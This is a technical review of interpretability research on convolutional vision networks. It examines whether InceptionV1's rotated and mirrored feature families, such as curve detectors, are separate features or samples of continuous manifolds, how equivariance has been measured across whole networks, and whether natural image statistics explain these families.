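Fel and colleagues argue that the large number of curve features comes from the autoencoder, not the network. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each active feature. Two directions could describe every point on a circle, but both would be active almost all the time. The penalty is lower when each arc has its own feature, because most features are then inactive.

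*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows this with points on a circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into arcs, with one feature active on each. Adding features slightly reduced the training loss, so an autoencoder could use dozens of them on the circle. In a separate simulation, representing one frequent manifold kept improving slowly with extra autoencoder features, while every other feature in the data needed only one. An autoencoder with 100 million features then discovered only about 3 million distinct features in the data.

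However, when Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped dividing the shape into ever smaller pieces and the loss levelled off early. Curves in photographs vary in contrast and clarity, so their activations probably vary in strength as well as direction. The researchers do not know which case is typical of real networks.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

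- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features describes the whole manifold. A circle needs two.
- **Shattering:** different features describe different parts and are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many redundant features overlap, and no small group describes the whole.

They tell capture, shattering and dilution apart by fitting a statistical model of which features are active together, after accounting for how often each is active. Links between features are mostly positive in capture, strongly negative in shattering and mixed in dilution. The autoencoders they trained on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, mostly showed dilution for quantities such as years and days of the week. This supports their general account, but they did not apply the test to InceptionV1.

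The argument explains the autoencoder's features better than it explains the units. Fel and colleagues cite the spread of curve detectors across orientations, in both the 2020 units and the 2024 autoencoder features, as the expected result of using a sparse model that does not match the data. But the ten curve units were in the trained network before anyone fitted an autoencoder to it, so their separate tuning is a property of InceptionV1, however one interprets the number of autoencoder features.

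If a method that looks for single directions tends to divide a manifold, the block-sparse featurizer, which looks for blocks, may tend to join separate features that lie close together. Fel and colleagues treat the idea that activations are sums of points on manifolds as a hypothesis, and the curve result is consistent with it. The three papers behind the continuous explanation all come from the company Goodfire and share several authors, so they are not independent confirmations.

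### Units that repeat after half a turn

Olah and colleagues say that some feature families repeat after 180 degrees because the pattern they detect is symmetric, as a line is. For curve detectors that repeat after 180 degrees, Fel and colleagues instead propose that the detectors respond to the second harmonic of the curve manifold.

The two accounts agree about the responses. If a response is the same at θ and θ + 180°, its odd harmonics must be zero, because adding 180° reverses their sign, so the second harmonic is the lowest one left. Curve units could produce such a family if each late unit had weights of +1 from early curve units with the same or the opposite orientation and −1 from the perpendicular ones. The multipliers would be ŵ(1) = 0 and ŵ(2) = 4, so only the second harmonic would pass through, and the late units would respond equally to "(" and ")".

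The two accounts give different sources for the repetition, and the order of the layers favours the symmetry account for most of the known families. Complex Gabors and line detectors both repeat after 180 degrees, but they come before the curve units of mixed3b, so they cannot take their input from a curve manifold in that layer. The line detectors could even produce part of the second harmonic in the curve block.

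The symmetry account also covers more cases. A square hatch texture looks the same after a 90-degree rotation, so a detector for it has only harmonics that are multiples of four. If units could freely read single harmonics of the curve manifold, we might also expect some to respond to curves every 120 degrees, since the third harmonic has about two thirds of the variance of the second. Fel and colleagues do not name any, although such a unit may not be useful to the network. Their account remains plausible for units in mixed3b that respond to curves in opposite directions. One could test it by removing the second harmonic of the curve units in mixed3a and checking whether these mixed3b units lose their response.

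### How to tell the explanations apart

Drawings of two crossing curves would directly test whether the copies are separate features. In the manifold model of Bhalla and colleagues, each active manifold contributes one point to an activation vector, so a single orientation loop can represent only one curve at a given position. If the units were pure cosines, curves at 0 and 90 degrees would together produce the same response as one stronger curve at 45 degrees, and the responses to curves at 0 and 180 degrees would cancel. If the copies were separate features, two could be active at once, and the response would be close to the sum of the responses to each curve alone. The real units are more sharply tuned than cosines, which should make two curves easier to distinguish, but the published harmonic analysis used one curve at a time.

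Training autoencoders of different sizes from different starting points would also help distinguish the two possibilities. Separate features should reappear at the same orientations, and their number should stop growing once the autoencoder is large enough. Samples of a continuous loop could appear at any orientation, and a larger autoencoder could add more. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found only weak matches between the individual features of different autoencoders, but strong agreement about positions along each manifold. A similar result for the curves would favour a continuous code.

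One could test this without depending on the choice of autoencoder by keeping only the first three harmonics of the curve units' responses and checking whether the circle and spiral units in the next layer, mixed4a, still work normally. If they do, they use a smooth code for orientation. If they need the sharp peaks of particular curve units, the separate detectors matter to the computation.

Fel and colleagues compared how many bits different models need to describe the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer. Models that used blocks of two to four directions needed fewer bits than those that used single directions. Running the same comparison on the curve activations in mixed3b would show whether one block also describes them in fewer bits than separate directions.

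### Counting the members of a family

If the features are separate, a family has a definite number of members. Counting only the ten curve units would be too low, because the features Gorton found in the gaps would also be members. A hole in a family would mean a missing detector, unless a combination of units supplies it.

If orientation is continuous, the number of units measures only how densely they sample it. Ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors would then differ in sampling, not in the number of features. Counting autoencoder features would be no better, since a circle can yield 4, 8 or 24 of them. The angle after which the family repeats and the number of harmonics in its responses describe it more reliably. Three harmonics take up six dimensions, plus one for the constant. Ten evenly spaced units could keep up to four harmonics fully separate, so they would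 have spare capacity with three, and a small gap between units might lose little information.

The units can be counted under either explanation. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so replacing ten units with two that contain the same first harmonic would change the next layer's input. Therefore, even if the curve units sample one continuous code for orientation, that would not explain why training produced ten of them at roughly regular angles.

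## How much rotation and reflection equivariance do whole networks learn?

Olah and his collaborators found the families in InceptionV1 by looking for them, so their work doesn't show how much of a typical layer such families make up. Other researchers have scored whole layers or networks, using different definitions of equivariance. Some of these scores would miss a perfect family of rotated units, and others can give a perfect score to a layer that has no such family.

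### Fitting a linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi look for one linear map M that works for every image:

f(gx) ≈ M f(x)

Here f is the network up to a chosen layer and g is a flip or a rotation. For convolutional layers, M first moves each activation to the position where g takes it, then applies small filters that mix the units. They insert M into the trained network, feed in transformed ImageNet photographs, and adjust only M until the later layers classify the photographs as well as possible.

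AlexNet's top prediction is wrong for 43% of upright photographs and 75% of photographs flipped upside down. Applying learned linear maps to the features removed most or all of the added error, and also substantially reduced the errors caused by quarter turns. In AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, the first few layers were easier to correct than layers with coarser grids. For left-right flips, a learned map was no better than leaving the features alone, because the networks already classify mirror images well.

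In the 2019 version of their study, Lenc and Vedaldi also counted the AlexNet units that need no mixing. They let as many units as possible predict themselves, as long as classification got no more than 5% worse:

| Layer | Units | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 54% | 55% | 44% |
| conv2 | 256 | 51% | 18% | 11% |
| conv3 | 384 | 62% | 34% | 31% |
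| conv4 | 384 | 89% | 32% | 26% |
| conv5 | 256 | 99.6% | 18% | 22% |

From conv2 onwards, most units fail the test for quarter turns, so rotating the image moves information between units. Families of rotated features would have this effect, but so would other arrangements.

Conv5 may contain mirror pairs even though the left-right column seems to rule them out. The count depends on classification, so mirror partners can also be counted as invariant. Suppose a later unit adds the outputs of a left-facing and a right-facing snout detector. A left-facing snout gives (1, 0) and its mirror image gives (0, 1), so the sum is 1 either way. If M fails to exchange the two detectors, accuracy doesn't suffer, and both count as invariant.

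### A linear map without copies

An exact linear map does not require copies, even in a layer of ReLU units. Let L be the brightness of the left half of a patch and R that of the right half, and take a layer with two units:

- a = L
- b = L + R

Brightness is never negative, so ReLU leaves the activations a = L and b = L + R unchanged. Mirroring the patch swaps L and R, which gives a′ = R = b − a and b′ = b. No unit measures R, so a has no mirror partner, but the map (a, b) → (b − a, b) is still exact for every image. For L = 3 and R = 1, the activations change from (3, 4) to (1, 4).

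This is consistent with the result that Bökman and Kahl use, which says that only reordering and positive scaling give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU. That result assumes that the sums before ReLU can take any values. Here they are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. In a real layer, ReLU sets many sums to zero, which rules out most maps that mix units, though some may still work on photographs.

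A permutation test would reject this layer, because it must match each unit with exactly one partner. A permutation also has much less freedom to fit the data than a general linear map. A linear map between 256 units over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights, while a permutation involves only 256 choices of partner, and no unit can be chosen twice. If a permutation still predicts the activations for new images well, the most likely reason is that the units have rotated or mirrored counterparts, or are symmetric and serve as their own partners.

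Lenc and Vedaldi's maps for AlexNet were not close to permutations. When the image was flipped upside down, their best sparse maps for the early layers used 25 weights to predict each activation, while a perfect family would need only one. The other weights could correct for small differences between imperfect copies, so this result does not rule out families.

### Looking for rotated partners

Bruintjes and colleagues score single units. For unit c and rotation g, they compute

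E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr(f_c(gx), g f_c′(x))

where f_c(x) is the unit's feature map and corr is the correlation between two maps. They turn the image, look at the map of unit c, and search the layer for a unit whose map for the upright image, once turned, looks the same. For the four Sobel kernels, K2 finds K1 and the score is 1. A symmetric unit such as a Laplacian finds itself. A separate invariance score compares each unit only with itself, so a large difference between the two scores points to copies.

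The measure uses correlation rather than the more common cosine similarity because cosine similarity depends on the average activation, which varies between layers. In a test on ResNet-44, cosine similarity scores had a correlation of 0.63 with activation size, compared with 0.11 for the correlation-based scores.

The researchers ran pretrained models on 2,000 ImageNet photographs rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The four convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than a vision transformer or MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes image patches without convolution or attention. In every network, the early layers had more equivariance that was not invariance than the late layers did. Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, was among the networks with the most rotation equivariance before the final layers, but among the least equivariant at the end.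 The researchers present these results as graphs and did not measure reflection equivariance.

The measure can score a layer too high or too low. Two units can be matched to the same partner, and the formula as written allows a different partner for each image, although the partners in a fixed family do not change between images. A wider layer also has more candidates, so its best match will be higher by chance. An untrained network of the same width would be a useful baseline. The score is too strict for some real families. For example, a quarter turn does not map ten evenly spaced curve units onto one another, so even a perfect family of ten would lack exact partners.

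Rotation equivariance before the final pooling step had little correlation with ImageNet accuracy across the six models, though six is a small sample.

### Mirror pairs across a complete network

Bökman and Kahl test reflection equivariance in all layers at once. They flip every kernel in a trained network left to right, then reorder the units so that their activations match the original network's as closely as possible. If every unit is symmetric or has an exact mirror partner, and the weights between layers follow the same pattern, the reordered network is identical to the original, and averaging the two networks' weights changes nothing. If the units do not match, averaging mixes different features and accuracy falls.

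They call the relative loss of accuracy the GCNN barrier, after group convolutional neural networks:

barrier = (A − A_merged) / A

A is the average accuracy of the original and the flipped network. For example, a ResNet-50 had 80.3% accuracy on ImageNet both before and after flipping, and merging the two versions reduced it to 75.9%, so the barrier is about (80.3 − 75.9)/80.3 = 5.5%. The table gives barriers after a correction that restores each unit's usual range of activation. The "flip penalty" is an extra training term that penalizes different outputs for an image and its mirror image.

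| Network | Data | Training | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR10 | No flipped images | 5.0% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR10 | Flipped images | 4.0% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR10 | Flipped images and flip penalty | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Older standard recipe | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Newer standard recipe | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Older recipe and flip penalty | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Four methods without labels | 8.1% to 16.6% |

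Separately trained networks also learn similar units, so these numbers should be compared with the results of merging two different networks. Merging two VGG11 networks, both trained with flipped images, gave a barrier of 5.1%. The VGG11 trained without flips therefore matched its own mirror image barely better than those two networks matched each other. The evidence from ImageNet is stronger. Merging two separate ResNet-50s lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, according to earlier work that Bökman and Kahl cite, while merging one with its mirror image lowered it by 2.9 or 4.4 points, depending on which of the two standard training recipes was used.

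Small differences in the table mean little, because the results also depend on image width. Photographs 224 pixels wide do not fit the network's grid symmetrically, since a kernel that moves two pixels at a time from the left edge misses the right edge. With images 225 pixels wide, the barrier fell from 0.5% to 0.007% under the flip penalty but rose from 3.8% to 5.6% without it.

The barrier combines all layers into one number, so it can't show which layers contain the mirror pairs. It also doesn't distinguish pairs from symmetric units, and the VGG11 networks seem to have learned a mixture of both. The matching method sometimes fails even on networks with built-in pairs, mainly because many kernels in those networks are close to zero. Bökman and Kahl's argument also applies to quarter turns, but they tested only left-right flips.

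### Very small rotations

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how quickly equivariance begins to fail as an image starts to turn. If R(t) rotates by a small angle t, their Lie derivative is

D(x) = d/dt [R(−t) f(R(t)x)] at t = 0

The network processes the slightly rotated image, R(−t) turns the output back, and D is the rate at which the result changes with the angle t. Class scores have no spatial layout, so they don't need to be turned back. The final measure is the squared length of D, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs. The method cannot measure reflection equivariance because an image cannot be reflected by a small amount.

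They compared 410 image classifiers. For small shifts, more accurate models had lower equivariance error, and convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly. They report the same trend for rotation in a graph. Bruintjes and colleagues found an advantage for convolutional networks in the intermediate layers and for quarter turns, so the two results need not conflict. After the final pooling step, the vision transformer had the most rotation equivariance of their six models. A transformer can therefore give stable outputs for rotated images with fewer rotated copies of features in its intermediate layers than a convolutional network has.

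Inside a network, a rotated family would count as an error under the Lie derivative, because R(−t) rotates the feature maps back but does not exchange units. An example is a family of N units with responses cos(θ − θₖ) at the centre of rotation, where the angles θₖ are evenly spaced around the circle. As the image turns, each response changes at the rate −sin(θ − θₖ). For three or more units, the squares of these rates add up to N/2, as do the squares of the responses. This perfect family therefore has an error of 1 relative to the size of its responses, while circle detectors would have an error of 0.

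Schlesinger and colleagues found this problem in an experiment with sets of points in a plane. They divided the error by the size of the features. A network with exact built-in rotation equivariance had an error of 0.9999, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary network trained with rotated data and 0.64 for one trained without it. An untrained network had the lowest error, 0.25, because its output was almost constant. The criticism does not affect the comparison of the 410 classifiers, because their class scores should be invariant to small rotations. It does mean that the comparison provides no evidence about families.

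### Effects of augmentation and capacity

Adding rotated images to the training data mostly affects later layers. Bruintjes and colleagues trained small seven-layer networks on handwritten digits, excluding 0, 1, 6 and 8, which can look alike after a rotation. Some networks were trained only on upright digits. Others were trained on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, to classify either the digit alone or both the digit and its rotation. Rotation equivariance was about the same in all the networks until the late layers. In the early and middle layers it was much higher than invariance, so even the networks trained on upright digits seem to have learned rotated copies of features.

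*SEIS* reports a similar effect of depth in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, another set of tiny photographs. Training with transformed images raised the equivariance score in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and the invariance score in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. The transformations combined rotations of up to 15 degrees with small shifts and changes of size, so the scores do not isolate the effect of rotation. The method also pairs each unit with itself. Schlesinger and colleagues showed that it treats an exchange of units as lost information, so it would miss a rotated family.

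Adding flipped images to the training data lowered the VGG11 barrier only slightly, from 5.0% to 4.0%. The flip penalty had a much larger effect. Training on mirror images does not force a network to produce exactly the same output for an image and its mirror image. VGG11's outputs for the two differed on average by 41% without flips, 28% with flips and 6% with the penalty.

The evidence on how network capacity affects learned equivariance comes from translation. Bruintjes and colleagues trained networks of the same depth with one, two, four or eight times as many units per layer, and found more translation equivariance in the intermediate layers of the narrower networks. They suggest that smaller networks have a greater need for efficient representations. Gruver and colleagues found the opposite trend at the output, where equivariance error fell as models grew. Both results can be true,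 because Bruintjes and colleagues found the same amount of invariance at the end of their networks regardless of width.

Neither result shows how capacity affects rotated copies. In the networks of Bruintjes and colleagues, translation equivariance and invariance were equal, which means that after the image was shifted, no unit matched another unit better than it matched itself. Copies also take up units, so a very small network may not have room for them. Bökman and Kahl illustrate this with the function |x|, which two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), compute exactly. With only one unit, ReLU(x) is correct for half of the inputs, while a layer that must be equivariant to a change of sign can only output 0 everywhere, which gives twice the average error of ReLU(x).

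### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The newest measure for whole layers, from Schlesinger and colleagues, uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). They record a layer's activations for a set of images and make a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of images. They make a second table from the rotated images, centre both, and compute the cosine similarity between the tables. Exchanging units does not change the similarities in a table, so a perfect family scores 1. Rotating or reflecting the activation space does not change them either, so a score of 1 does not require copies. The combinations s, d₁, d₂ and t of the four edge responses would also score 1, but the layer with L and L + R would not.

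With quarter turns, training on rotated images increased the last layer's CKA for most image tasks but not for colouring grey photographs. The researchers suggest that colouring depends more on texture than on position. The results are recent, but they come from small convolutional networks, U-Nets and vision transformers, which are not comparable to the largest current models.

Studies of larger pretrained models test rotated images but don't look for units that are rotated copies of each other. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares an image's overall feature vector with that of its rotated version. Similarity fell as the rotation angle increased in every encoder, most steeply in DINOv2 and less steeply in SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This comparison measures invariance, and a model with perfect rotated families could score high or low on it. *Stimulus symmetries can confound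 representational similarity analyses* (2026) examines the final features of ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2 for 360 rotations of a single handwritten character, which is too narrow a test to show how a whole layer behaves.

*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tests what information each layer contains about rotated objects. In its hardest test with block figures, only layers 18 and 19 of the largest DINOv3 model kept the information needed to solve the task. A layer can keep information about a rotation without having units that exchange places. None of these studies counts rotated or mirrored units in a large current vision model.

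### How typical are the InceptionV1 families?

Rotated copies appear to be common in the early layers of convolutional networks. The linear maps, the partner search and the hand-sorted families all support this, although only the partner search checks complete layers for copies. Inception-V3's high scores suggest that InceptionV1 may have more rotated copies than many other networks. The decline with depth also fits InceptionV1, where rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers.

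Left-right reflection differs from rotation. Standard ImageNet networks are much closer to their own mirror images than to each other, so other networks probably contain mirror pairs or symmetric units too. But the barrier does not show where in the network these units are, and the AlexNet count can include mirror pairs among the invariant units, so neither confirms that mirror pairs become more common in the middle layers.

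Upside-down flips behave more like rotations, at least in AlexNet. This makes sense because an upside-down flip is a left-right flip followed by half a turn, so a layer that handles left-right flips but has lost its rotated copies will also fail on upside-down images. None of these measurements covers hue shifts, so the evidence for the colour families still comes from hand-sorted units.

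## Do the statistics of natural images explain the families?

When Olah and his collaborators catalogued the early units of InceptionV1 in 2020, they left open why features so often form families. One possible reason is that edges, curves and texture boundaries occur at every orientation in photographs, so a detector that is useful at one orientation should be useful at the others too. Convolution assumes that a pattern that appears in one part of an image is likely to appear in other parts, and Castro and colleagues extend this assumption to other angles.

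As you follow a smooth closed outline once around, its direction turns through 360 degrees. A single round object therefore has edges and curves at every orientation, even if it never appears upside down. If the object is in focus against a blurred background, its outline also forms a high-low frequency boundary at every orientation.

The account makes two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that a network that detects a pattern at one orientation will also have detectors for others. The second is that more units will respond to the most common orientations. Most experiments with altered training images test the second claim.

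### Orientations in patches and in whole photographs

Vertical and horizontal contours are more common than oblique ones. Coppola, Purves and colleagues showed this in *The distribution of oriented contours in the real world* (1998) by applying orientation-sensitive filters to a large library of digitized scenes. The pattern held indoors, outdoors and even in entirely natural settings, so buildings cannot be the only cause. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli found the same pattern in photographs in *Cardinal rules* (2011). Gravity is a likely reason, since trees grow upwards and water lies flat. Petroff et al., in *The world through infant eyes*, mention arguments that human vision evolved its greater sensitivity to these orientations in a world governed by gravity.

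The size of the bias depends on the scene. *Temporal Statistics of Natural Image Sequences* compares an open field with a forest, using patches that cover 30 degrees of the visual field. At eye level in the open field, the horizon was by far the strongest oriented structure. In the forest, vertical contours were about as strong as the horizon, and all other orientations were much stronger than in the open field. Torralba and Oliva (2003), in *Statistics of Natural Image Categories*, relate such statistics to scene categories more generally.

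ImageNet, the source of InceptionV1's training photographs, has the same bias. Henderson and Serences measured about 1.3 million of its images with Gabor filters at 36 orientations and four stripe widths, and found that vertical and horizontal orientations were the most common (*Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, 2021).

Curves may be more evenly distributed across orientations than straight edges. A square with rounded corners, for example, has only vertical and horizontal sides, but its four corners together contain an equal length of curve facing every direction. A strong bias in edges therefore may not produce an equally strong bias in curves. *The Effect of Local Orientation Change on the Detection of Contours* reports that gently curved contours are more common in natural images than sharply curved ones, and that their frequency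 declines more slowly beyond about 40 degrees of bend.

A whole photograph, unlike a small patch, has a clear top and bottom. In *Psychophysical study of image orientation perception*, Luo, Crandall and colleagues (2003) asked people which way up 1,000 colour photographs were. For typical images, accuracy was close to 98% at high resolution, and 84% when people had to rely largely on low-level features. It is much harder to tell whether a photograph has been mirrored. Text makes the reversal obvious, but most animals, vehicles and landscapes look equally plausible either way round.

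### Rotated copies early, mirror pairs later

These statistics predict how families should change with depth. Let p_s(x) be the probability of finding the pattern x in a patch of size s. A transformation T is a symmetry of the patches if

p_s(Tx) = p_s(x)

for every pattern. For small patches, this is roughly true of rotations, apart from the bias towards vertical and horizontal. For patches large enough to contain a dog's head, it fails badly, because upside-down heads are rare. For the left-right mirror, it is nearly true at every size.

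Units in later layers receive input from larger parts of the image. The data account therefore predicts that rotated copies will appear in early layers and disappear once units respond to patterns as large as heads and bodies. Mirror copies should be useful in every layer, but they should be harder to notice in early layers, because rotating an edge or a symmetric arc already produces its mirror image.

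| Transformation | Small patches | Whole photographs | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Approximate symmetry | No symmetry | Early layers |
| Left-right mirror | Near symmetry | Near symmetry | All layers |
| Upside-down flip | Approximate symmetry | No symmetry | Early layers |
| Hue shift | No symmetry, but many hues occur | No symmetry | Uneven families |

The prediction fits InceptionV1, where mirror pairs replace rotated copies in the middle layers. It also fits the decline of rotated copies in VGG19 and in the partner searches. But researchers already knew the pattern when they offered the explanation, and the fit does not rule out other causes. For example, a classifier might lose rotated copies with depth because its later layers combine them into units that respond similarly at any orientation.

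Castro and colleagues tested whether photographs reward rotated copies. They added a penalty to the training of the early layers, based on groups of four kernels. In one version, the penalty for a group was

Σ ‖wⱼ − L wₖ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of kernels in the group and L applies the rotation that should turn wₖ into wⱼ. The penalty is zero only if the four kernels are exact copies at quarter turns. Some of their methods for encouraging or enforcing such copies consistently improved accuracy on new images. This is what the data account predicts, since forced copies would waste kernels if the patterns occurred at one orientation only. However, almost any sensible restriction on the weights can reduce overfitting, so the gain is not specific evidence about orientation statistics.

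Symmetric data does not fully explain copied units. Symmetry makes it useful to treat an image and its transformed version consistently, but a layer can do this without copies, as the example with left and right brightness showed. Bökman and Kahl conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant as a whole will also be equivariant layer by layer. They prove this in some cases and show that it is false in general. If the conjecture holds for ordinary image classifiers, it would partly explain how symmetric data leads to mirror pairs, since these classifiers give similar answers for an image and its mirror image.

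### Did InceptionV1 see mirrored photographs?

Many training recipes mirror photographs at random, which makes the training data exactly left-right symmetric. Pairs of mirrored features could therefore come from this mirroring instead of the photographs themselves.

The published description of InceptionV1 does not establish whether the network was trained on mirrored images. Szegedy and colleagues used mirrored crops when they tested the network, averaging its outputs over 144 crops per photograph. They describe training with crops of different sizes and shapes and random changes to lighting and colour, but do not mention mirroring. They also say that their sampling methods changed substantially during the project, so the omission does not rule out mirrored training images.

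Adding mirrored images to the training data may matter little, since it brought Bökman and Kahl's VGG11 networks only slightly closer to their own mirror images. Photographs, taken as a set, are already close to mirror-symmetric.

### Hue has no comparable symmetry

Shifting every hue in a photograph by 120 degrees turns green grass blue or red. The result looks wrong at any scale, so neither small patches nor whole photographs are symmetric under hue shifts.

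Colour variation would be symmetric across hues if red, green and blue had equal variances and every pair had the same covariance. With variances of 1 and a shared covariance c, the variance would be 1 + 2c for brightness and 1 − c along every hue. In photographs, red and blue are usually less correlated with each other than either is with green. If the red-blue covariance were 0.85 and the other two 0.95, the variance would be 0.15 along the axis from red to blue but only about 0.016 along the axis from green to magenta.

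If the statistics of natural images explain the families, hue families should be uneven, with more units for the more common contrasts. It is easier to explain why units for less common contrasts exist at all, because a detector for green against magenta can be useful even if this contrast is less common than orange against blue.

Rotating a colour-contrast unit by half a turn swaps its two hues, so the rotations also explain some of the hue copies. For colour centre-surround units, rotation cannot turn a green spot on magenta into a magenta spot on green, so both kinds of spot have to be useful independently. Counting InceptionV1's colour units by hue and comparing the counts with the contrasts in ImageNet would test the prediction about density.

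### Why covariance is not enough

Even perfectly symmetric data do not automatically produce rotated copies of a feature. Principal component analysis, for example, uses only the covariance between pixels to find the patterns along which image patches vary most.

If the covariance between two pixels stays the same when both rotate around the centre of the patch, the components are angular harmonics. Four pixels at the corners of a square are enough to show this. Let each pixel have a variance of 1, and let the covariance be a between neighbours and b between opposite corners:

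| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 2a + b |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − b |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 2a + b |

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the four components have variances 3.3, 0.3 (twice) and 0.1. They are the same combinations as s, d₁, d₂ and t for the edge responses. Only the two with variance 0.3 are rotated copies of each other, and any other perpendicular pair formed from them would work equally well. On a larger patch, each harmonic m above zero comes as a pair of patterns 90/m degrees apart, never as a family of eight or ten copies.

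The components also lack the compact shape of a Gabor filter. Because natural images have roughly the same covariance at every position, the components tend to be waves that extend across the whole patch. The stronger vertical and horizontal contours in photographs can determine which pair of patterns the analysis produces, but they do not add members to the family.

### Sparse coding and independent components

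Oriented filters do emerge from photographs under a different objective. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Olshausen and Field represented each patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ. They chose the patterns and their weights aᵢ to minimize

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term measures the error at each pixel. The second is a cost that favours weights near zero, and λ sets its importance. The simplest cost is S(a) = |a|. When trained on unlabelled patches of natural scenes, the method learned patterns that resemble Gabor filters at many positions, orientations and sizes.

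A steerable edge filter shows why the cost favours more orientations. Two patterns, at 0 and 90 degrees, can represent an edge at any angle. An edge at 45 degrees needs a weight of about 0.71 on each, for a total cost of 1.41. A third pattern at 45 degrees represents the same edge at a cost of 1. If all edge directions are equally common and the patterns are evenly spaced, the average cost is

2 tan(Δ/2)/Δ

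where Δ is the spacing in radians and each pattern has a fixed size. The cost is 1.27 with two patterns, 1.05 with four and 1.01 with eight. Negative weights cover the reversed edges, so ReLU units would need twice as many.

Most of the saving comes from the first few copies, so in this example sparsity explains why a code should have more than two orientations but gives little reason to prefer ten over eight. Real Gabor filters can be more sharply tuned than this simple edge filter, in which case further copies would save more.

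Independent component analysis instead looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Bell and Sejnowski applied it to natural scenes in *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters* (1997). It also produced localized, oriented filters, some similar to Olshausen and Field's.

The oriented filters come from higher-order structure in photographs, which covariance does not capture. Normally distributed noise with the same covariance as photographs has the same distribution in every direction once it is rescaled to equal variance, so no set of filters gives more independent outputs than another. Photographs differ because they contain edges, so an edge filter responds weakly to most patches and strongly to a few.

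Other training objectives produce similar filters. *Spatio-Temporally Efficient Coding Assigns Functions to Hierarchical Structures of the Visual System* describes a hierarchical model trained on natural scenes, whose lower units were Gabor-like and whose upper units had more complex patterns. Since different methods give similar results, the images themselves probably explain much of why Gabor filters appear at many orientations.

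The agreement is strongest for the first layer of a convolutional network. It is less informative about curve or high-low frequency detectors, which need several layers. InceptionV1 also learned to classify photographs rather than reconstruct them, and its training objective had no explicit penalty for active units.

### Training on rotated photographs

To test how training data affect orientation tuning, Henderson and Serences made three versions of ImageNet, rotated anticlockwise by 0, 22.5 and 45 degrees, and trained four VGG-16 networks on each. A circular mask with soft edges hid the photographs' straight borders, which would otherwise have revealed the rotation. They also left out the random mirroring used in VGG-16's original training recipe. In the 22.5-degree set, the common orientations are 22.5 degrees anticlockwise of vertical and horizontal. Mirroring would have added two more,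 22.5 degrees clockwise of vertical and horizontal.

The 22.5-degree version is the most informative because a square pixel grid could favour vertical and horizontal lines, or perhaps diagonals, but 22.5 degrees is not a special angle on the grid.

To measure the networks, the researchers filtered photographs until they contained only a narrow range of orientations, with 48 images for each of 180 orientations. For each unit, they calculated the Fisher information, which measures how well the unit's response distinguishes an orientation θ from nearby ones:

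FI(θ) = f′(θ)² / v(θ)

Here f′ is the slope of the unit's tuning curve and v is the variance of its responses to different images at the same orientation. A unit contributes most on the flanks of its tuning curve, where a small rotation changes its response, and nothing at the exact peak.

They added up the information from all the units in a layer and compared its level around the expected orientations with a baseline between them:

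bias = (FI_peaks − FI_baseline) / (FI_peaks + FI_baseline)

A value of 0 means no bias, and 0.5 means three times as much information around the expected orientations.

The bias depended on the training images. Networks trained on upright photographs distinguished orientations best near vertical and horizontal. In the other two groups, the best orientations shifted by 22.5 and 45 degrees, and the bias was about as strong. In each group, more units preferred the orientations that were common in the training images, and the most narrowly tuned units were usually among these units.

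Untrained networks had no excess of units tuned to vertical and horizontal, but their deepest layers showed a weak bias in Fisher information, perhaps because of the square grid, kernels and pooling regions. The bias was about five times as large in the deepest layer of the upright networks. The rotated networks developed equally strong biases at other angles, so the grid cannot account for the main effect.

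In a pretrained VGG-16, the bias toward vertical and horizontal exceeded the untrained level from the fifth layer onwards and grew with depth. This trend may depend on the test images, which contained mostly coarse detail. When the test images were fine stripes, many first-layer units also preferred vertical or horizontal, and the preference changed little across layers.

### What the rotation experiment says about families

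The experiment is good evidence that the orientations in the training data affect how many units prefer each orientation. It changed only the orientation of the data, with four networks per condition, and the units' preferred orientations shifted accordingly. The same mechanism could space the members of a family unevenly, so the irregular spacing of InceptionV1's curve units is not evidence against the data account. The experiment does not show whether the gaps between those units fall at rare curve orientations.

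The experiment with rotated photographs provides little evidence about whether image statistics explain the existence of the families. Rotating every photograph by the same angle changes which orientations are common, but every version of the dataset still contains all of them. The researchers also examined the tuning of single units without checking whether those units detect the same pattern. The tuning curve they used did not fit about 30% of units. Their test images covered only 180 degrees and had randomized stripe positions, so they could not distinguish an edge from its reversal or "(" from ")".

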